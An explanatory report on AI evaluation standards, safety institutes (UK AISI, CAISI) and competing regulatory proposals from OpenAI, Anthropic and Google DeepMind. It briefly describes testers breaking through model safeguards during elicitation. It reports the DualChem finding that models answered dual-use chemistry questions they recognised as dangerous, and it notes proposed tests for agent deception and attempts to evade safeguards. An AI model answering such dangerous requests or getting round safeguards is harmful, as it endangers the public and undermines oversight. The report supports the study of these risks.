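# Why AI developers ask governments for common evaluation standards, and whether they wait for them

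## What evaluations, safety institutes and standards are

An evaluation of an AI model is a structured test of what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others), called "developers" here, evaluate their own models before launch. Since 2023, governments have also tested these models through small technical bodies known collectively as safety institutes. The two most relevant here are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Third-party evaluators, which are neither developers nor governments, do similar work.

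These testers have no common set of rules. When the British government founded its institute, it wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that developers' own safety research had "no common standard in quality or consistency". Developers have since asked governments for one more than once. To judge that request, readers need to know what the standard would contain, and the easiest place to start is with a single test.

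### One evaluation, from question to score

In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed in partnership with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the questions cover topics such as the design of molecules and the procedures for making them. Experts curated the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. All concern "dual-use" chemistry, where the same procedure can yield a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale put the questions to about 30 leading models and reported on both their ability and their behaviour. A typical model answered half of the questions correctly, and the best about two thirds. Models often recognised a question as potentially dangerous and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected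 refusals to become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but they found no such pattern.

Neither finding shows how much danger a model adds, because measuring that requires a baseline. A model that answers 67% of the questions adds little if novices with a search engine could answer 60%, but a great deal if they could answer only 10%. (These novice figures are invented for illustration.) Evaluators call this difference "uplift", meaning the help a person gets from the model beyond what that person could manage without it.

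The score also depends on how hard the tester tries. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the institute's methods for drawing out a model's full ability, known as elicitation. Its testers reword prompts, adjust the model's settings, train it further on similar tasks, break through its safeguards, and build software around it that supplies tools or queries it repeatedly. Testers who do none of this tend to underrate the model. The institute keeps the tasks it practises on separate from those that count towards the score, because using the same tasks for both would overrate the model. It concedes that it still has a long way to go before it can claim to draw out as much ability as a well-motivated attacker might.

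Question sets take the least effort of any kind of evaluation. For hacking, the institute often uses "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must find a hidden item in a target computer system, so success is clear and can be scored automatically. It also has experts probe a model by hand, and it runs studies that compare people working with and without AI help. These methods require very different amounts of time and effort, and the institute has piloted using them in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A worrying result leads to another week or two of manual work, and a large jump in ability leads to several weeks of intensive study. The institute describes this scheme as an ideal that it has yet to reach. It does not know how far quick tests can substitute for intensive ones, and if a quick test missed a danger, the more thorough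 tests would not follow.

### The four layers of a common test

DualChem is a test. A standard, in the sense that concerns developers, is an agreed set of rules under which different testers can reach comparable results and everyone knows what follows from them. Such a common test has four layers:

1. Which risks to test. For DualChem the government picked chemistry, according to Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy.
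2. How to run the test: the tasks, the elicitation, the number of attempts, the baseline and the scoring.
3. How to report it: who sees the result, in how much detail, and what stays secret.
4. What a result triggers, which might be stronger safeguards, a delayed launch, or nothing at all.

People who say they want "common standards" may have any of these layers in mind, and agreement on one does not guarantee agreement on the next. Agreement comes most easily on which risks to test for. The British and American institutes have both for some time given priority to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons. Yet on 24 November 2026 the American body was still seeking public comment on a draft about how to measure uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American body's parent agency;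 "SI" is the US government's new term for AI.) Two governments can agree that chemical weapons matter and still test for them in ways that give the same model different scores.

Safety institutes also differ in how much they publish. UK AISI has released Inspect, the software in which it writes its tests, so other testers can use it. But it keeps the details of its methodology confidential to prevent manipulation and publishes only selected results, as the British technology trade association techUK (2024) explained. Fenkell points out that models learn tests that circulate widely, after which a high score may reflect familiarity with the questions. Keeping a test secret avoids this problem, but if an evaluator publishes nothing, the public has to take its results on trust. The American institute has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*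 (2026), an Associated Press report, and in August 2026 members of Congress began to ask why its reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped appearing.

The last layer depends on the others. UK AISI wants to identify "capability thresholds", abilities that signal a potentially severe risk and should prompt action to reduce it, and to define in advance which test results count as crossing them. Suppose two governments adopted the same threshold, say 60% on a chemistry test, but one allowed a single attempt with safeguards in place while the other removed the safeguards and allowed ten attempts. The same model could cross the threshold in one country but not the other, even though the governments appeared to agree. Sometimes testers have a method and a score, but nobody has said what should follow from the result. DualChem is an example, since Fenkell says that the government must analyse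 the results and make the policy decisions.

Governments can also publicly settle one part of an evaluation scheme and leave the rest unclear. In August 2026, a White House official announced that the administration had finalised voluntary tests of hacking ability, but did not immediately say which metrics the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

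### How the institutes arose

The British institute began with AI companies' promise of access to their models. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, who persuaded each of them to let a government task force test new models before release. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes what followed. In June Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access", but nobody had worked out what that meant technically. Officials asked for the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), which are a developer's most valuable property. The companies refused. Officials then found that they could run their planned tests through an ordinary chat interface, and dropped the request. They also feared that the companies might watch the tests and adjust their models to pass.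 As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to require individual testers to identify themselves.

Outside testers got access to models before launch (pre-release access) when there was still no agreed method for testing them. The companies negotiated the terms and could say no. According to TIME, officials concluded that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than pressing them.

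In November 2023 Sunak gathered governments and companies at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit and turned his task force into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the second day, names ten countries, the European Union, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The participants agreed that it was important to work together to test the next generation of models for dangers to national security, safety and society, both before and after deployment. Developers remained responsible for designing and running safety tests. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure outsiders also tested the models, and planned to share the results with other countries where they safely could.

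The statement is much weaker on standards. Governments would "work towards shared methodologies on testing" and develop shared standards "in due course", but they set no date and named no one to write the standards. Developers that joined in at Bletchley therefore accepted that testing would start now and common rules would come later.

The British institute's founding paper limits the institute to evaluating models, conducting research and passing information between companies and governments. It is not a regulator, takes no responsibility for release decisions and does not aim to declare any system "safe". Its testers have since justified that last restriction on scientific grounds, saying the field is too young for an evaluation to serve as a certificate. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee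 that the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister.

Its American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, arose from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. The government placed it inside NIST, an agency that has worked on measurement for more than a century. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025), writing the next day, saw a continuing commitment to standards, with the emphasis moved from safety to "secure innovation". On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal use, as the White House's *Fact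 Sheet* (2026) announced. By late October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "CAISI" is still the more convenient abbreviation because the access agreements of May 2026 use it.

The American center also makes voluntary agreements with developers, according to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, assesses foreign models for hidden weaknesses, and helps industry develop voluntary standards. It must also represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and work for American dominance of international standards. That last task is hard to reconcile with the hope that it will settle neutral rules together with other countries. ABC News puts its budget at $10 million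 a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and reports that it has no permanent leader. Two former officials told the reporter that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which worries critics who want its findings free of political influence. Others think that closeness to the President could bring it more prominence and money.

### The access agreements of 2024 and 2026

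The American institute got its first formal access to models in August 2024, through memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after their public release, and would work with the companies on research into evaluating and reducing risks. It also planned to work closely with its British partner to suggest safety improvements. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

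Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed with agreements on 5 May 2026. By then, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. This affects the quality of a test, because when a model refuses a dangerous question, evaluators learn that its safeguard works but not whether it could have answered. The new agreements also allow testing in classified environments. The arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda, a spokesperson told Axios in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

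Both announcements concern access and research. Neither mentions a power to stop a launch, a common method binding on all five companies, or a score that would require anyone to act. In terms of the four layers, the agreements let the government choose risks and run tests, but they don't specify what would follow a bad result.

### Three meanings of "waiting"

If developers want a common test and governments have promised one only "in due course", do developers wait for it? "Waiting" can mean three kinds of conduct, each requiring different evidence.

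The plainest way for a developer to wait is to keep a finished model from the public, or refuse outside testers access to it, until common rules exist. Launch dates and access agreements are the evidence for whether a developer has done this. The agreements of 2024 and 2026 show that five developers granted access without a finished standard, but they don't show whether any of them ever delayed a launch.

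A developer might instead launch on schedule but leave its own test methods unsettled because it expects a government method to soon replace whatever it writes. Signs of this in the company's published safety policy would be thresholds with no test attached, or methods that stay vague from one version to the next.

A company can also wait by making its promises conditional. It may test thoroughly, using its own detailed method, and still promise to pause or strengthen its safeguards only if its rivals must do the same. The evidence for this kind of waiting is in the wording of the company's commitments and in what it does when the condition is not met, since its launches and test results would not show it. Later sections compare each of these meanings of waiting with the developers' record.

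## The developers' case for one test written by government

AI companies were asking for common tests before any government had an institute to write them. In June 2023 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration was looking at how to hold AI developers to account, and Anthropic (2023) advised it to fund research into better evaluations. The company wrote that rigorous, standardised tests take a lot of time and money to develop, and it envisioned the agency setting standards with NIST. Developers have since asked for much more. In 2024 they mostly wanted to know what government testers were doing. By 2026 OpenAI was proposing a compulsory federal test, and the head of Anthropic wanted officials to have the power to stop a company from training a dangerous model.

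### Early requests in Britain and America

In February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, the Financial Times reported that companies were already complaining about the British tests, citing unnamed people familiar with the process (recounted in Gale, 2024, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*). The companies wanted to know what the tests were for, how long they would last and what would happen if the institute found a fault. They had no legal duty to change or delay a product because of the tests, and they urged the institute to work faster. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, answered that the companies had agreed to testing before release and that the institute was now putting this into practice. A government spokesperson added that the institute would share its findings "as appropriate" and that companies should act on any risk before launch. Neither Hogarth nor the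 spokesperson gave a time limit for the tests or defined a fault.

Because the sources are anonymous, readers cannot tell how many companies complained, or how strongly. Their questions were still reasonable, since it is hard to plan a launch around a test that might take two weeks or two months, and a company cannot prepare for a fault if it does not know what counts as one. The companies wanted one tester to state its timetable and say what its results would lead to, and developers have repeated those two demands in almost everything they have asked for since. Nothing in Gale's account suggests that the companies also wanted every country to run the same test.

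In the same month, NIST was collecting advice on its duties under President Biden's executive order, which included guidance on evaluation and testing. It received 202 comments, and Axios summarised those of the large technology companies. Most of these companies wanted compatibility with other standards more than a common test. Google asked for a general roadmap that would work with standards under development elsewhere. Meta and Amazon wanted NIST to build on technical standards that industry already had or was writing. OpenAI pointed to its own internal testing and urged the government to work with outside experts in particular fields. Its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) put the evaluation and auditing of AI capabilities first among its three topics. Anthropic was the only company in the summary to ask for a common test, telling NIST to spend its "limited resources" on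 a robust, standardised benchmark that companies could follow in addition to their internal systems.

Later that year, more than 60 companies, non-profits and universities wrote to Congress asking it to authorise the US AI Safety Institute before the end of 2024, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*. The group, a non-profit, led the letter with the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had joined a similar appeal in July. The institute existed only under an executive order, which a later president could revoke. Authorisation would have given it a basis in law. Committees in both chambers had already advanced bills to do this, the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House.

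Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and one of the letter's organisers, wanted the government to lead on "voluntary standards and testing". Campaigners for stricter rules and companies wary of them could both sign the letter, because it did not specify what would follow a bad test result. By June 2026 Congress had still not made the American institute permanent, and OpenAI was again asking it to do so.

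### OpenAI's letter to California

In 2025 the argument moved from how a government should test models to which government should have a say. California was considering its own rules for the developers of the most capable models. On 11 August Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent Governor Gavin Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He asked the state to consider a developer compliant if it had either signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or entered into a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency, such as CAISI. The Code is a voluntary document through which developers can show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the Code, and it already had an agreement with CAISI,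 so it would have qualified on both counts.

Lehane argued that state rules that duplicated or contradicted federal and European ones would burden companies without making anyone safer. He said national bodies could run tests "that a state simply cannot do", because some tests require sensitive information and expertise in national security. He also argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey the laws of American states and would gain if those laws slowed their competitors. He wanted California to exempt small developers from duties that larger companies could more easily bear. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) linked the letter to the about 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures that year and feared that some of them would become a patchwork of conflicting rules.

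The two routes to compliance differ more than the letter implies. Lehane described the European Code as containing requirements similar to many that California was considering, so a company that followed it would be doing much of what the state wanted. But the agreement with CAISI set no score that a model had to reach, so under OpenAI's proposal a developer could have met the state's requirements by agreeing to take a federal test, whatever the result.

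His argument from expertise also supports only part of the exemption he wanted. California has no classified laboratory and would probably do a poor job of testing a model for its knowledge of nerve agents. But a state doesn't need classified information to make a company publish its safety plan or report an accident, and California later imposed both duties in SB 53. OpenAI has since come to support that law, and by 2026 it was describing SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as the foundation on which Congress should build.

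### The blueprint of June 2026

OpenAI gives its fullest account of what it wants in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law dated 2 June. The blueprint would make testing by CAISI compulsory, but only after several earlier steps.

Congress would first strengthen CAISI, which would run the test, by making it permanent, funding it, and letting it hire technical staff quickly at competitive pay. Its director would report to the Secretary of Commerce or another senior cabinet-level official. National security agencies would lend it people and data, and it would have access to classified computers large enough to evaluate the most advanced models. OpenAI wants CAISI to take on new duties gradually, each with the staff and money to carry it out. This is sensible for such a small agency, but it means the compulsory test has no starting date.

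Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. The agency would measure what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains in the product as people would use it. The law would set thresholds for when an updated version needs a new evaluation, so that a company could release small improvements without repeating the process each time. CAISI could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". OpenAI leaves that decision with the developer, who would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

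CAISI would also have to meet a deadline fixed by law. If it missed the deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an annotated copy of the blueprint from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, concludes that the requirement therefore binds only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. For the rule to have real force, the agency would need enough people and tools to keep up with every major release.

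A deadline is also a problem because the most worrying models take the longest to test. Under the British institute's tiered scheme, alarming results lead to further weeks of work. If the law allowed a hypothetical 30 days (OpenAI names no figure), testers could finish with a harmless model in time but still be testing the most alarming one when its developer became free to release it. OpenAI's worry is fair, because without a deadline an understaffed agency could hold up a launch indefinitely through no fault of the company. A law could set a deadline and still allow CAISI an extension when its early results look bad, but the blueprint doesn't provide for one.

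Developers would still face some pressure. A company that released a model against CAISI's advice would have to do so publicly. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to keep advanced systems off government computers unless they have undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and to stop buying products that depend on unevaluated models for sensitive work. A developer that wanted government customers would then have a commercial reason to let the evaluation finish. However, the blueprint does not say that a model has to do well in the evaluation, only that it has to undergo one.

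Tests before release cannot show what a company is doing with its models between launches. OpenAI therefore proposes periodic technical assessments of developers above certain capability thresholds. CAISI would write the standards for these assessments and certify private organisations to carry them out. The assessments would focus first on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI, and on powerful models that a company uses only internally. A separate annual audit would check whether the company was following its own safety framework and the law. The Institute for Security and Technology questions the need for a new market of private assessors. It suggests that government staff might work faster and more independently, since there are only about five leading companies to examine.

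This part of the blueprint qualifies OpenAI's support for one test. The company asks for common standards, but it also wants to remain free to share models with independent researchers and other testers before or during CAISI's review, and it warns against a "single institutional gatekeeper". CAISI would decide how certified assessors work, but other bodies could also examine a model.

The last element is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Under the strategy OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", states pass similar laws, Congress turns them into a national framework, and that framework then displaces state laws on the same risks. States would keep their authority over subjects such as electricity and the protection of young people. The federal law would take over much of what states already require of companies, including published safety frameworks, incident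 reports and independent audits. But a state could not add a stricter test of its own during the years when CAISI was still hiring.

### "Consistent and repeatable"

By mid-July, six weeks after the blueprint, the US government had twice stepped in to restrict or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The Trump administration was also writing a framework for testing the hacking ability of the most capable models, which it hoped to have in place by early August. On 15 July, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the government was "understandably" testing models before that framework was complete. He wrote that companies had learned from the process that "we need a consistent and repeatable approach at both the state and federal levels".

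Lehane expected the framework to set standards, timelines and processes, much the same things that companies had wanted from the British institute two years before. By 2026 he could also defend them on security grounds. He argued that a clear procedure would get powerful models sooner to government, the defenders of critical infrastructure and allies, who need them to stay ahead of attackers. On this view, a government test is partly a way of getting a model into use. He also told states to stay away from "highly technical reviews", which federal experts with access to classified systems could do better, and said that neither a patchwork of state laws nor an "undefined federal process" would work. OpenAI had asked California in 2025 to defer to CAISI, but it was now complaining about federal testing as well, because officials had not yet said how the testing would be done.

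### Anthropic and the power to block

Until 2026, Anthropic campaigned mainly for transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. It then came to support compulsory testing as well. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the change in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a law written too soon might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He thought that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, had removed that doubt. He argued that advanced AI now resembled cars, aircraft and drugs, and that governments should regulate it much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft.

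In Amodei's scheme, a qualified third party would have to test models above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects might run them. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release. A company page with the same title, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, limits the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) by developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The company opposed preemption of state law unless Congress passed something at least as strong as its own proposal.

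Anthropic was privately showing lawmakers a rather different draft bill. Reuters reported this on 16 October in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), after Politico had obtained the text. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if it foresaw imminent harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court.

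The bill's treatment of evaluators matters more for a common test than these thresholds do. Outside evaluators would have to assess each developer, but they could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what makes a model safe. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, stresses this point and compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The bill would have required testing, but each evaluator could have chosen its own method. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on preemption was "not precise enough",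 promised to revise it, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

Six weeks later the company's public position was stronger than either earlier version. At the end of November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offered what he called an early outline of possible legislation, built on five principles. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

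- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or put one to use internally, and they would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or third parties that they license, would carry out "rigorous, mandatory testing" for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks.
- Evaluators working inside each company would have roughly the same access as its employees.
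- A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help to build its successors.
- The law would also moderate how fast AI advances across the whole industry.

Under the testing principle, the government could block internal training and internal use as well as commercial release if they posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Stanton also quotes Amodei's condition that such decisions should follow a well-defined administrative process, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". This is a large change from October, because evaluators would need a licence, which implies that somebody sets standards for them, and the government could block models that no customer ever sees.

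Governments would need more from a common test to block a model's training than to block its release. Before a release, testers can examine the finished model. Before or during training, they would have to rely on partly trained versions, earlier models, or forecasts of what more computing power will produce, and someone would have to decide in advance how much such evidence is enough to stop the work. Amodei's outline does not discuss this. If governments cannot yet agree on how to measure finished models, they are some way from agreeing on when to stop training.

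### Why government should write the test

The best reason for government testing is that governments know things other testers do not. To judge whether a model's instructions for making a weapon would work, a tester has to know what works, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. OpenAI points to three things a private company cannot reproduce: classified intelligence, secure computers, and expertise in defending against cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A government can give outsiders security clearances, but it still decides what they may see.

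This reason does not apply to every risk on the developers' lists. No ministry holds a classified method for measuring recursive self-improvement. The OpenAI blueprint concedes that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure it, and proposes that CAISI develop methods with developers, academics and foreign partners. Developers also want a repeatable test, but neither the company nor a foreign institute can repeat one whose questions are classified. Officials could give companies most of the certainty they want by publishing the procedure, the time limit and the consequences while keeping the questions secret.

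Developers also appeal to legitimacy. Somebody has to decide how much danger to other people is acceptable in return for a useful product, and a company that decides alone has a financial interest in the answer. OpenAI therefore holds that democratic governments should determine the rules and safeguards. This argument is strongest when applied to the decision that follows a test, yet OpenAI would have CAISI examine the model and then let the company decide whether the risk was worth taking. Amodei would give the final decision to the state, but his June proposal also called for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

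Predictability matters to companies whatever they think of the risks. If they know the procedure and the time limit in advance, they can plan a launch, and officials have less room to improvise. Events in the summer of 2026 gave both OpenAI and Anthropic reason to value this. But a lenient test can be as predictable as a strict one, so a developer's wish for clear rules is weak evidence of how strict it wants them to be.

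A compulsory test could also put competitors on the same footing. Careful testing takes time, so a developer that does it may lose its lead to a rival that skips it. Amodei applies the point to safety, arguing that even if most companies behave well, one that doesn't is enough to put the public at risk. Stanton quotes him as saying that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Voluntary standards like those the 2024 coalition wanted do nothing to stop such a company. An American law does not bind a Chinese developer either, which is why Amodei pairs his proposals with controls on chip exports and on remote access to data centres.

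OpenAI (2025) wrote of levelling the field for start-ups, which it wanted California to exempt from rules designed for big companies. Anthropic's thresholds for revenue and research spending would have a similar effect. Critics nonetheless fear regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to their own advantage.

Finally, a single test might spare developers from answering the same questions for several authorities. This was the main argument of the letter to California. OpenAI's blueprint would remove some duplication between states, but it would add a federal evaluation, periodic assessments and an annual audit, so it is uncertain whether developers would have less work overall.

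### Where the companies part

The 2026 proposals cover overlapping risks and call for outside scrutiny. They differ on what the government may do with a test result and who decides how the testers work.

| | OpenAI's blueprint, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October (Stanciuc; Hashim) | Amodei's outline, November (Stanton; Mowshowitz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI, plus private assessors | Private evaluators | Government agencies, licensed private testers, or both |
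| Who controls the testers' standards | CAISI | Nobody; evaluators certify themselves | Government, through licences |
| What government can stop | Nothing | Release or use, by court order in narrow cases | Release, internal use and training |
| State laws on the same risks | Overridden | Overridden | Mostly free to go further |

The companies disagree most plainly about state law. OpenAI wants one national framework, with no stricter state rules. Amodei now wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and endorses. He adds that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. OpenAI's blueprint likewise rejects blanket protection from liability. But a company that accepts a federal floor gives up some of the predictability OpenAI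 wants, because California may one day require a second, harder test.

The developers also propose different institutions. Axios reports that Amodei's FAA would be able to block a release from the first day, although Anthropic's own summary allows policymakers to begin with a less strict approach. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposes a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would set accepted standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would give the work to a standards body that industry funds and the federal government oversees.

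## The case for a standards body paid for by industry

OpenAI's blueprint relies on CAISI becoming an agency that can test every major model on time, but in July 2026 the center seemed to be moving away from that goal. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that its director, Chris Fall, had resigned after about three months, and that the center appeared to have lost influence in a struggle over which part of the administration should lead on AI. The administration had earlier dropped its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. An agency that turns away people who have worked for AI developers will struggle to recruit, since much of the expertise in testing advanced models is in the companies that build them.

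Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, a policy paper from June 2026, proposes a private regulator that developers would fund and a federal agency would supervise. Such a body could pay market salaries, employ people with security clearances and keep pace with a technology that Google considers too fast for "traditional bureaucracy". On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, published a more demanding proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Google's plan would start with yearly audits of whether each company followed its own safety procedures, while Hassabis wants a standards body that would test the models themselves. He expects most of the money to come from industry, because large-scale testing needs expensive specialists and a lot of computing power.

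### The model: FINRA

Both proposals borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency responsible for the stock market, oversees it. FINRA writes binding rules for its members, but the SEC can veto them. FINRA also inspects firms and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. Its board must have more representatives of the public than of the industry, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

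FINRA's power comes from a law that has no equivalent in AI. With few exceptions, a firm must belong to FINRA to deal in securities with the American public, so expulsion can put it out of business. An AI company that quarrelled with a voluntary standards body would lose little except some good publicity.

### From voluntary review to a required pass

Hassabis would identify frontier developers by what their models can do. The standards body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its maker as a "Frontier Lab". Anthropic's proposal instead uses computing power and money. Google objects that computing power alone catches some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. But it would accept a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times Anthropic's figure, until someone develops a better measure.

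A threshold based on performance also has a drawback, because somebody must run the benchmarks before anyone knows whether the rules apply. Hassabis does not say who would do this for a company that has not come forward. He expects companies to want the title, which he called a "prestige kind of asset" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. They may want it while it brings few burdens, but that is less likely once a frontier model can fail an evaluation.

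At first, frontier developers would voluntarily share each model with the body up to 30 days before release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could hand over its model two days before launch and still comply. The body would test for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and other high-risk fields, and would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security was at stake. It would test agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) for signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Hassabis also wants it to check that developers put digital watermarks on AI-generated images and that models reason in text that people can read. Those two checks concern product design, so the body would set engineering rules as well as measure danger.

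The tests would change often, "perhaps quarterly to start", as models outgrew the old ones. Developers would help write the first tests. Later the body would build its own and keep them secret from developers, so no company could tune a model to the questions. This order is practical because the companies have the expertise, but the tests would be least independent in the years when the body was earning its reputation. Frequent changes would also limit how "consistent and repeatable" the process could be, in OpenAI's phrase, because a model that passed in March might fail in September.

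Hassabis writes that once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", models could quickly be required to pass it before release in the United States. This is stricter than OpenAI's blueprint, which lets a developer release a model whatever CAISI finds. But Hassabis does not say who would decide that the procedure was ready, or by what measure, and an industry body could not block releases in the United States without legal authority from the government. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now directs research at the safety non-profit LawZero, said he understood the pragmatic case for starting with volunteers but criticised the plan for being voluntary. He said "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system, and wanted independent audits of whether companies had met the standards.

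Under Hassabis's proposal, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier developers if the danger became serious enough.

### Altman's international forum

Sam Altman's plan starts from agreement between governments. He raised it on 17 June at the G7 summit in Evian, France. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", he told leaders, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). Days earlier, the US government had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), Chris Lehane of OpenAI told reporters that common standards might help democratic countries keep access to frontier models. The prospect of keeping access gave the other leaders a reason to be interested that had little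 to do with safety.

Altman gave more detail in a Financial Times article on 1 July, summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Government representatives and independent technical experts would sit on the forum, which would act as a check on developers and on the commercial pressure to race. Altman would offer access to the technology as the incentive to join, while Hassabis would begin in one country and rely on developers' wish to sell there. The two plans are compatible, since an American body could write the tests and an international forum could adopt them. Hassabis hopes his standards body would lead to shared international standards.

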